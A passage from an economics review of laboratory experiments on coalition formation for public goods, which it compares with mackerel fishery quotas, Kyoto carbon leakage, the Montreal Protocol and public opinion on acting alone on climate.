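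Players could join or refuse at any time during a round. Their screens showed how many people had joined, how many had refused and how many more the coalition needed. Players could therefore see when they had become critical, meaning that the coalition could no longer form without them. Players who care only about money should refuse while others can still fill the places and join once they become critical, so a coalition of exactly the required size should form every time.

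The experiment had four conditions, which combined two coalition sizes with two earnings gaps. If too few people joined, everyone earned $8. (These were experimental dollars, worth ten US cents each.)

| Members needed | Gap between outsiders and members | Earnings in the smallest coalition (member, outsider) | α above which a critical player refuses | Groups that formed a coalition | Average earnings when one formed (member, outsider) |
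|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7 | $10, $17 | 0.37 | 50 of 52 (96%) | $13.8, $20.8 |
| 6 | $7 | $10, $17 | 0.64 | 45 of 52 (87%) | $10.9, $17.9 |
| 3 | $15 | $11, $26 | 0.26 | 39 of 52 (75%) | $11.7, $26.7 |
| 6 | $15 | $11, $26 | 0.45 | 32 of 52 (62%) | $11.6, $26.6 |

(The α values follow from the inequality model and the earnings shown to players. The average earnings follow from the average size of the coalitions that formed.)

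Widening the gap from $7 to $15 lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points when a coalition needed three members and by 25 points when it needed six. The rate fell even though members of the smallest coalition gained more over the no-coalition outcome at the wider gap ($3) than at the narrower one ($2). People gave up more money to avoid being further behind, as the inequality model predicts.

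The effect of the number of members needed does not fit the model. A coalition of six leaves four free riders instead of the seven left by a coalition of three, so being a member should be less unpleasant and more coalitions should form. Slightly fewer formed, although most statistical tests found no clear difference. McEvoy and Stranlund suggest that larger coalitions are harder to coordinate, and cite two experiments from the 1980s in which groups of seven provided a public good less often when it required five contributors instead of three.

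Larger coalitions may have failed more often largely because more people could block them. Suppose everyone who can safely refuse does so, and each remaining critical player refuses independently with the same probability. The failure rates then imply that, with a $7 gap, this probability was about 1 percent when three members were needed and 2 percent when six were needed. With a $15 gap, it was about 9 percent for three and 8 percent for six. On this rough calculation, the larger gap made each critical player much more likely to refuse, while the number of members needed had little effect.

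McEvoy and Stranlund also predicted that the success rate would fall if the gap and the number of members needed rose together, from $7 and three members to $15 and six. It fell from 96 to 62 percent. They based the prediction on the loss from inequality, which rises from 5.44α to 6.67α, but a member's monetary gain also rises, from $2 to $3. With that gain included, the α at which a player refuses rises from 0.37 to 0.45. Under the full model, slightly fewer players should therefore refuse, so the drop in success does not support that model.

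Coalition sizes are also hard to explain by inequality aversion. An inequality-averse player may insist on extra members, since each one reduces the number of free riders and adds to the public good. For example, with three members needed and a $7 gap, a player with α = 1 would refuse to join a coalition of three but accept one of four, and coalitions in this condition averaged 4.3 members. A $15 gap should make more people insist on a fourth member, but the average was only 3.2. The cost of joining may have mattered more, since a fourth member gave up $12 at the $15 gap and $4 at the $7 gap.

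Coalitions formed more often when the gap was narrower, both when they needed three members and when they needed six. One weakness in the design is that McEvoy and Stranlund took the data for two conditions from earlier experiments at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and ran the other two at Appalachian State University. But the Massachusetts students had the narrower gap when the coalition needed three members and the wider gap when it needed six, so a general difference between the students cannot explain the pattern. The evidence still comes from only two sessions per condition, and it can't show whether people disliked the unequal earnings themselves or resented those who had refused to join.

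### Voting on minimum membership

According to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2015), almost all international environmental treaties take effect only once a minimum number of countries ratify them. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), twelve groups of six players voted on such a minimum, and the number with the most votes won. Players then decided whether to join the coalition. If too few joined, nobody contributed and everyone earned 10.

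In half the groups, all six possible contributions added to the public good. In the other half, only the first three did, so the group earned the most when exactly three people contributed. When all players had the same payoffs, a coalition of three earned its members 13.5 each and the outsiders 23.5 each. A coalition of all six earned its members 27 each if every contribution counted, but only 13.5 each if the last three added nothing.

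When every contribution counted, groups chose a minimum coalition size of six in 72 percent of rounds, and coalitions formed most of the time. When only three contributions counted, groups chose a minimum of three in 49 percent of rounds and a minimum of six in 26 percent. The efficient coalition of three formed in 23 percent of rounds, only slightly more often than the wasteful coalition of six, which formed in 18 percent. Even when a group had voted for a minimum of three, a coalition of that size formed only about half the time.

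The inequality model can account for both problems. A member of a three-player coalition gains 3.5 but earns 10 less than three of the five other players, so anyone with α above about 0.58 would rather have no coalition. The same player would accept a coalition of six, in which everyone earns 13.5. Choosing six members instead of three reduces the group's total earnings from 111 to 81, because each player who would have been an outsider earns 10 less and the members earn no more.

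Some players voted for a minimum of three and then refused to join when the coalition needed them. In the inequality model, this can make sense for a player who hopes to be one of the three outsiders and finds membership unacceptable. Because the groups stayed together for 20 rounds, these players may also have been pressing others to contribute a larger share. Taking turns would have given everyone an average of 18.5 per round, with no lasting inequality.

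In the claims game, a minimum that requires everyone to take part would not waste anything in this way, because the safe total is the same however many agents share the cut. The only danger is that the coalition fails to form. The experiment gives some reason to expect a high minimum to succeed when everyone's participation is useful. However, it had no comparison groups without a vote, so McEvoy and colleagues judged the benefit of voting by comparing their results with earlier studies.

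### How much members must contribute

A group might attract more members by asking less of each one. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested this idea with 500 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten that stayed together for ten paid rounds. A player who contributed q_i when the group's total was Q earned

10Q − q_i².

If all ten players act alone and selfishly, each contributes 5 points and earns 475. The group does best if everyone contributes 50, and each player then earns 2,500. A coalition of k members that maximizes its joint earnings requires 5k points from each. Theory predicts that three players will join, contributing 15 and earning 575 each, while each outsider earns 775. If the coalition requires only half as much, 2.5k points from each member, theory predicts that six will join. Each member still contributes 15 but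 earns 875, and each outsider earns 1,075.

Another version let members propose a minimum contribution after they learned how many people had joined. The lowest proposal then bound every member. The table compares these rules with two conditions in which nobody had to decide whether to join.

| Rule | Predicted members | Average members | Average earnings, all rounds | Average earnings, last five rounds |
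|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes freely | No coalition | No coalition | 905 | 712 |
| Members maximize their joint earnings | 3 | 3.5 | 959 | 889 |
| Members contribute half that amount | 6 | 3.2 | 727 | 688 |
| Lowest proposal binds members | 3 | 5.1 | 1,060 | 960 |
| Lowest proposal binds all ten players | Everyone must take part | 10 | 1,419 | 1,649 |

Halving the required contribution did not attract more members, so the coalition stayed small and provided less. More people joined when members could set the terms themselves. Under this rule, someone who joins and finds many free riders outside can propose a low minimum. Volunteers in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment had a similar safeguard, because they could reject the coalition after seeing its size. In both cases, people were more willing to come forward than the theory predicts when doing so did not yet commit them to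 paying for outsiders.

The safeguard also lowered the coalition's contributions. Members agreed on about 83 percent of the contribution that would have maximized their joint earnings, and this share fell by about 7 percentage points with each extra member. People were less likely to join after a round with a high minimum. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2014) conclude in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that this trade-off makes voluntary coalitions less effective than compulsory participation.

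A modest commitment still provides some public good, but in the claims game it may achieve nothing. If three agents at (8, 8, 8) must each cut by 2 and the most reluctant one will cut by only 1, adopting the lowest proposal leaves the risk unchanged. A rule that attracts members by letting them commit to less would therefore also have to cancel the cuts unless they add up to 6.

Changing the coalition's voting rule may not help much either. Dannenberg (2012), in *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games*, compared unanimity, qualified majority and simple majority. The rule affected how many people joined and how much they contributed, but had no statistically significant effect on overall welfare.

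### Higher and uncertain returns

As in the example of the 15 polluting countries, theory predicts smaller coalitions when each contribution is worth more. Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay (2025), in *Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods*, observed the opposite in groups of six. Each player had 10 units and could contribute all or none of them. At a return of 0.3, a coalition needs four contributors to be profitable in money terms. Each contributor earns 12, and each outsider earns 22. At a return of 0.7, two contributors are enough. Each earns 14, and each outsider earns 24. On average, 2.8 people joined at the lower return and 4.3 at the higher one.

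Ball and colleagues explain this with a model in which people also care about the lowest earner in the group. They built this concern into the payments by giving each of the 108 participants a weighted average of their own earnings and the lowest earner's, with a weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 on their own earnings. The model predicts that people join if this weight is no larger than the return. Members then vote on whether the coalition will contribute, and the majority decision binds them all.

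| Weight on own earnings | Return of 0.3: prediction and share who joined | Return of 0.7: prediction and share who joined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Join, 45% | Join, 74% |
| 0.5 | Stay out, 58% | Join, 81% |
| 0.8 | Stay out, 38% | Stay out, 61% |

The higher return made every type of player more likely to join, but the model was poor at predicting who joined at a given return. At a return of 0.3, the only people predicted to join did so less often than those with a weight of 0.5. Ball and colleagues estimate that meeting the model's condition raised the probability of joining by 20 percentage points. However, people met the condition more often when the return was high, so part of the estimated increase is probably due to the return itself.

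It is also unclear how much the coalitions added. In an earlier part of the experiment without coalitions, 31 percent of players contributed at the lower return and 78 percent at the higher one. When players could form coalitions, about 51 and 80 percent contributed, based on the joining and contribution rates. But this later part also introduced payments for the worst-off player's earnings, which give some people a reason to contribute even without a coalition, so either change could explain the rise at the lower return.

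The results of Kosfeld and colleagues only partly support the claim that higher returns produce larger coalitions. More coalitions formed at the higher return, but they averaged 3.5 members, compared with 3.8 at the lower return, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ball and colleagues report that *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* (Burger and Kolstad, 2009) found larger coalitions when returns were higher, although its theory predicted the reverse.

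Burger and Kolstad also made players uncertain how much a contribution would return. People contributed less under this uncertainty but more when they could form a coalition. Forming a coalition did not remove the uncertainty, whereas in the claims game the full cut removes it for everyone. That might make joining more attractive, but the inequality that led people to block coalitions in these experiments would remain.

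## Evidence from fisheries and climate agreements

In the laboratory, researchers set the limit, see every claim and can pay people to report what they expect of each other. They rarely have all this information about real agreements. Governments publish quotas and emissions but seldom what they expected other governments to do, and nobody learns exactly where a limit lies while use stays below it. Researchers can still see who cut their use, who didn't, and what happened to the resource.

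### Mackerel up to 2025

The North-East Atlantic mackerel fishery resembles the claims game more closely than most fisheries do. A few governments share one migrating stock, and each sets its own quota. Each autumn, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises them on the maximum total catch for the following year.

From 1999 to 2009, the European Union, Norway and the Faroe Islands shared the mackerel catch by agreement. The fish then spread into Icelandic waters. Iceland landed 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 in 2008, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025). Iceland's entry into the fishery led the Faroes to ask for new terms, according to Totland. Norway and the EU refused, and joint management broke down in 2010. Faroese landings rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. Norway's landings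 also rose, from 121,229 tonnes to 208,065, rather than falling to make room for the Faroese catch.

The Faroes rejoined Norway and the EU in a 2014 deal that left out Iceland. Since 2010, no agreement has covered every fishing party's quota, and total declared quotas have exceeded the advised catch every year.

| Year | Advised catch (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Spawning stock (million tonnes) |
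|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 527,000–572,000 | 885,000 | 877,420 | 8.9 |
| 2014 | 927,000–1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 1,401,766 | 12.9 |
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 8.7 |
| 2020 | 922,064 | 1,090,879 | 1,031,828 | 6.4 |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 1,056,526 | 4.2 |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | about 755,000 (forecast) | 2.7 (forecast) |

ICES calculates that mackerel catches have exceeded its advice by an average of 39 percent since 2010. Inside Climate News's *Europe Opens a New Front in the Mackerel Wars* attributes the stock's fall of more than 10 million tonnes since 2014 to aggressive overfishing.

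The same ICES assessment suggests that this is only part of the explanation. It estimates that the fishing rate stayed below the level that gives the largest long-run catch (0.191) in every year from 2009 to 2021. By 2021, the spawning stock had still fallen by more than half from its peak. Far fewer young fish were joining it, with 3.7 billion reaching the age of two in 2017, compared with about 26.6 billion in 2012. From 2015 to 2024, fleets took about 2.5 million tonnes more than the top of the advised range, while the spawning stock shrank by about 8.9 million tonnes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because fish left in the sea grow, breed and die. But a run of poor breeding years would have reduced the stock even if every government had followed the advice.

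Excessive claims also did no visible harm at first. The stock grew from 2010 to 2014 while governments ignored the advice, so a negotiator then could reasonably have doubted that the limit was as low as the scientists thought.

Official assessments of the mackerel stock could also change quickly. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024) put the stock above all its reference limits and advised a catch of no more than 576,958 tonnes for 2025. All six coastal parties (the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroes and Greenland) accepted that total in October 2024, according to the agreed record in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. Because they had not agreed on how to divide it, the quotas declared for 2025, including Russia's, added up to 32 percent more than the agreed total. In September 2025, after revising its methods,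 ICES put the stock below its critical limit of 3.07 million tonnes, the level below which the fish may no longer breed well. It cut its advised catch for 2026 to 174,357 tonnes.

### The mackerel cuts of 2026

No catch would have been safe in 2026. ICES estimated how likely the stock was to be below the critical limit in 2027 after catches of different sizes:

| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Chance that the stock is below the critical limit in 2027 |
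|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 174,357 (the advice) | 50% |
| 299,010 | 57% |
| 435,390 | 65% |
| 755,143 (no change from 2025) | 79% |

The risk rises steadily with the catch, as in the models where the threshold could lie anywhere within a wide range. A partial cut therefore lowers the risk, but no party can lower it much alone. If Iceland had given up its entire 2026 quota of about 31,000 tonnes, the risk would have fallen by less than two percentage points. The stakes are also lower than in the claims game, because falling below the critical limit would not necessarily mean losing the fishery.

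The parties even disagreed about what the science recommended. The normal ICES rule gives a catch of 299,010 tonnes for a stock of this size. ICES advised a lower catch because it expected 299,010 tonnes to leave the stock below the critical limit, a forecast that depends heavily on how many young fish will appear. PelAC (2026), an advisory council on EU fisheries for mackerel and similar species, points out that an ICES working group had used a more optimistic assumption about young fish, which would have led ICES to advise the full 299,010 tonnes.

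Most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in international waters, rejected an EU call to follow the lower figure (WeAreAquaculture, *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic*). On 15 December 2025, Norway, the UK, Iceland and the Faroes agreed on 299,010 tonnes instead. Their deal runs to the end of 2028 and continues after that unless a party gives a year's notice (UK government, *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations*, 2025). It gives the four parties 79.45 percent of the total, or about 237,600 tonnes, which is 36 percent more than ICES had advised for all fleets combined.

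Iceland joined an international agreement on mackerel for the first time, according to FiskerForum's *Party to mackerel agreement* (2025). The three parties to a 2024 deal adjusted their shares to include Iceland, in effect transferring fish to it.

The EU and Greenland stayed outside the coalition. At first the EU was more cautious than the coalition, basing its provisional quota on a total of only 156,921 tonnes (Baird Maritime, *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*, 2025). After talks in March 2026 on a full sharing agreement failed, the EU adopted the coalition's total of 299,010 tonnes. The European Commission (2026) explained in a letter to PelAC that it did so to avoid putting EU fishers at a disadvantage. This is rare written evidence of a government dropping its restraint because others did not match it. It fits the claims game, where holding back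 is worthwhile only for an agent that expects the others to hold back too.

The Commission calculated that the coastal parties' quotas added up to about 108 percent of the total. Russia, which also fishes the stock, set a quota of 67,548 tonnes. The table compares these quotas with what each party landed in 2024.

| Party | Landed in 2020 (tonnes) | Landed in 2024 | Quota for 2026 | Change from 2024 |
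|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 211,672 | 250,186 | 78,900 | −68% |
| Iceland | 151,534 | 89,614 | 31,400 | −65% |
| UK | 203,726 | 225,562 | 91,300 | −60% |
| EU and Greenland | 265,458 | 172,684 | about 85,000 | about −51% |
| Faroe Islands | 69,064 | 72,163 | 35,900 | −50% |
| Russia | 128,817 | 84,526 | 67,548 | −20% |

(The quotas of the four parties to the deal follow from their shares, before any fish carried over from 2025. The figure for the EU and Greenland is what remains of the 108 percent.)

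Everyone cut their quotas, though by very different amounts, and the four that signed the deal mostly cut more than those outside it. The Commission complains that Norway and the UK awarded themselves much larger shares than they had in 2020, when they took 40 percent of landings. Their quotas make up 57 percent of the agreed total, but only about 44 percent of all the quotas that governments declared for 2026.

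Russia most closely resembles the outsider in the theory. In a statement carried in Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026), the Commission blames the state of the stock on years of overfishing, "particularly by the Russian Federation". But Russia took only 9 percent of the landings in 2024, and its 2026 quota is smaller than its landings in any year since 2011. Its share rose because it cut by a fifth while the others cut by half or more.

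The other NEAFC members responded by limiting Russian catches in international waters to 1,495 tonnes and agreeing neither to refuel ships that exceed this limit nor to take fish from them at sea, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters* (2026). The EU, the UK and Iceland also closed their ports to such ships. The measures took effect on 28 August, late in the year, although the EU had begun to turn ships away in July, as The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reported. The Faroes, also a member, have kept their fishing ties with Russia and will let it catch 4,959 tonnes of mackerel in 2027 in exchange for cod and haddock in the Barents Sea, according to Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027* (2026).

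The stock has recovered slightly. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, puts the 2026 catch at around 400,000 tonnes, more than twice the advised amount but roughly half the 2025 catch. It estimates the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the critical limit. The institute attributes the recovery to both the smaller catch and a fair number of two-year-old fish joining the stock, so it was partly due to luck.

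ICES now advises a mackerel catch of at most 352,938 tonnes for 2027, which would still leave a 33 percent risk that the stock falls below the limit in 2028. *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*, from the Russian trade outlet Fishnews, reported that the six coastal parties accepted this total in October 2026 but again failed to agree on shares. They also began 2025 with an agreed total but no agreed shares, and quotas that year exceeded the total by a third. In November, NEAFC adopted the same figure for 2027 and allowed Russia 1,765 tonnes of it, with sanctions for exceeding that amount. Russia voted against, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*.

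Since 2024, the coastal parties have found it easier to agree on a total catch than on how to divide it. A party that expects a sharing deal to reflect past catches has a reason to claim a lot now, even if it would prefer a smaller total. Iceland's years of large catches preceded its 12.5 percent share, and the EU industry group Europêche says the four-party deal rewards overfishing. The one-round claims game leaves out this motive, so high quotas do not necessarily mean that a government is willing to run the risk.

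### Kyoto and carbon leakage

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels, while developing countries accepted no limits. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011.

The countries that stayed in met their targets, some by buying emission credits. Part of the reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc, which happened before the protocol existed. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

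Simply comparing committed and uncommitted countries can't show what the Kyoto Protocol did, because the countries that accepted limits might have cut emissions anyway. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, 2012) compares how emissions changed from 1995 to 2007 in 40 countries, some with commitments and some without. To address the selection problem, it uses membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for Kyoto commitment. Governments that join one international institution tend to join others, and a war crimes court should have no effect of its own on emissions.

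Aichele and Felbermayr measured both the emissions produced inside each country and its carbon footprint, which adds the emissions from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports. Commitments under the Kyoto Protocol reduced domestic emissions by about 7 percent but left the footprint unchanged. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. They concluded that the protocol had at best no effect on world emissions.

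The estimate is reliable only if court membership is unrelated to other causes of rising imports. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and many committed countries ratified Kyoto in 2002. If trade with China grew fastest in the countries that joined the court, the estimated effect of Kyoto would include an effect of Chinese exports.

Aichele and Felbermayr ran a sharper test in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), using trade between pairs of countries. They examined whether the carbon content of a trade flow changed when only one partner had a Kyoto commitment. Commitments raised the carbon in committed countries' imports from uncommitted countries by about 8 percent. Imports also became about 3 percent more carbon-intensive, which suggests that dirtier production in particular had moved.

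The 8 percent figure is the rise in the carbon content of these imports, not the share of the cuts that leaked. That share, the leakage rate, is the increase in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home that caused it. If a group of countries cuts 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14 tonnes as a result, the rate is 14 percent. A rate of 100 percent would match the case in the claims game where the outsider takes up everything the pair gave up.

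Most estimates of the leakage rate come from economic models that simulate a policy before anyone adopts it. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 such studies in a 2014 meta-analysis. Without taxes on the carbon in imports, the estimates typically ran from 5 to 25 percent, with a mean of 14 percent. With such taxes, the mean fell to 6 percent.

Studies of what happened after the EU began charging for emissions in 2005 have found less carbon leakage. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan, 2019) compared industries that faced higher and lower costs under the EU's emissions trading system, and found no evidence that higher costs shifted trade towards imports. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) examined companies with plants both inside and outside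 Europe, and found no sign that they moved their emissions abroad between 2007 and 2014.

Carbon prices were low for much of that time, and governments gave exposed industries many of their permits free, so these results are weak evidence of what a high price would do. They also leave out leakage through fuel markets, which the simulations include. When one group of countries burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more, even if no factories move.

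The simulations and the later studies estimate leakage at well below 100 percent. The 2012 Kyoto estimate is the exception, because an unchanged footprint implies that trade cancelled the entire cut. Under most climate policies, outsiders therefore probably undo a modest part of the cuts others make, but the larger problem is that they don't cut their own emissions.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Every UN member state has since joined it, and production of CFCs has almost ended. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

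Unlike Kyoto, the protocol penalized countries that stayed out. Its members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later products that contained CFCs. They could extend the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them. A non-member could keep using CFCs, but it lost its suppliers or its export markets, and factories could not move there to serve customers in member countries. The restrictions reduced both the gain from free-riding and the scope for leakage. Barrett has long argued that they were central to the protocol's success. The threat to restrict trade was also more credible than a threat to stop cutting emissions, because restricting trade protects members' own producers from cheaper competition.

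Because nearly all countries joined, members hardly ever had to carry out the threat. This could mean that the threat deterred countries from staying out, or that they wanted to join anyway.

Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites US government estimates from the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if it had made its cuts alone. In the claims game, this corresponds to an agent whose acceptable cut is far larger than the price, so it acts whether or not anyone else pays.

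James Murdoch and Todd Sandler reached a similar conclusion in 1997 from data on 61 countries. They found that each country's cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s matched what it would have chosen in its own interest, with richer countries cutting more. They interpreted the early Montreal Protocol as mostly formalizing what its members were already willing to do.

This explanation works less well for poorer countries. They had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer and planned to make many more refrigerators. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to cover poorer members' extra costs. Because these countries faced the offer of payments and the threat of trade restrictions at the same time, we can't tell from their decisions how much each mattered.

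The penalties on Russian mackerel are based on the same reasoning as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, but have fewer means of enforcement. Russia can land fish in its own ports, and one of the countries that apply the NEAFC limit still swaps mackerel with Russia.

### Is free-riding the real obstacle?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger question whether free-riding explains weak climate policy at all. They argue that if governments held back for fear of free riders, their policies should depend on what other governments do, but they find little evidence of this. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, most other industrial countries still went on to ratify it. Many governments have also adopted climate policies without waiting for a treaty that binds their competitors.

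Some researchers propose that the main conflict over climate policy is within countries. Climate policy creates losers, such as coal companies and their workers, and winners, such as makers of clean technology. In their view, policy depends on which side has more power at home, and it changes when governments change. If this is right, a treaty that solves the free-rider problem might achieve little, because the groups that lose from climate policy would still oppose it.

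Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in the same journal in 2023 that the evidence does not count against free-riding. In the standard model, a country compares the cost of each emissions cut with its own benefit from it. If that benefit does not depend on what other countries do, the country's best choice does not either, so it will not reward others for cutting or punish them for failing to cut. The model predicts that each country will do less than would be best for all of them together, but this still allows for a good deal of unilateral policy.

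The reply rebuts the claim that unconditional policies refute free-riding. But it also makes free-riding harder to test, because a country that cuts emissions a little for its own benefit looks much like one whose domestic opponents have blocked deeper cuts. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how much the government would have cut if it had counted the benefits to other countries.

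The two explanations can both be true. A coal company's lobbying is more likely to succeed if most of the benefit from closing mines goes to foreigners, because fewer voters then have a reason to oppose the lobbying.

Aklin and Mildenberger's test is stronger evidence against models with a tipping point. In the claims game, an agent's best choice depends on the others' claims, so unconditional behaviour would be surprising, at least among countries close to their cut-off. The EU's change of course on mackerel in 2026 is the kind of conditional behaviour that Aklin and Mildenberger looked for in climate policy and rarely found. It involved only a handful of parties that sell the same fish, so one party's restraint clearly benefits its rivals.

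### What voters say about acting alone

If fear of free riders limits climate policy through public opinion, people should support cuts less when they learn that other countries are not cutting. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries for *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014). Few respondents thought a country should limit its fossil fuel use only if others did the same. Many more favoured punishing polluting countries with economic sanctions or public criticism, especially countries that broke a treaty. Respondents thus preferred penalties, as in the Montreal Protocol, to threatening to give up their own cuts.

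Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found in 2015 that support for unilateral climate policy in the United States and India held up fairly well against arguments about what other countries were doing. In a later experiment, Liam Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer told people in the United States and China that other countries were likely to miss their targets under the 2015 Paris climate agreement. This did little to reduce support for the agreement.

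Other countries' participation matters more when people choose between treaties. In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, the UK and the United States pairs of possible agreements. Features such as cost, the number of countries taking part and the penalties for breaking the rules varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one. People preferred agreements that cost less and included more countries.

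The results are compatible, because someone can prefer a treaty with many members and still want their own country to act if the treaty has few. This resembles an agent that would rather cut to 6 along with everyone else but will cut to 5 if only one other agent joins in. But survey respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, while many participants in the coalition experiments, who had real money at stake, turned down a profitable agreement when it left free riders outside.
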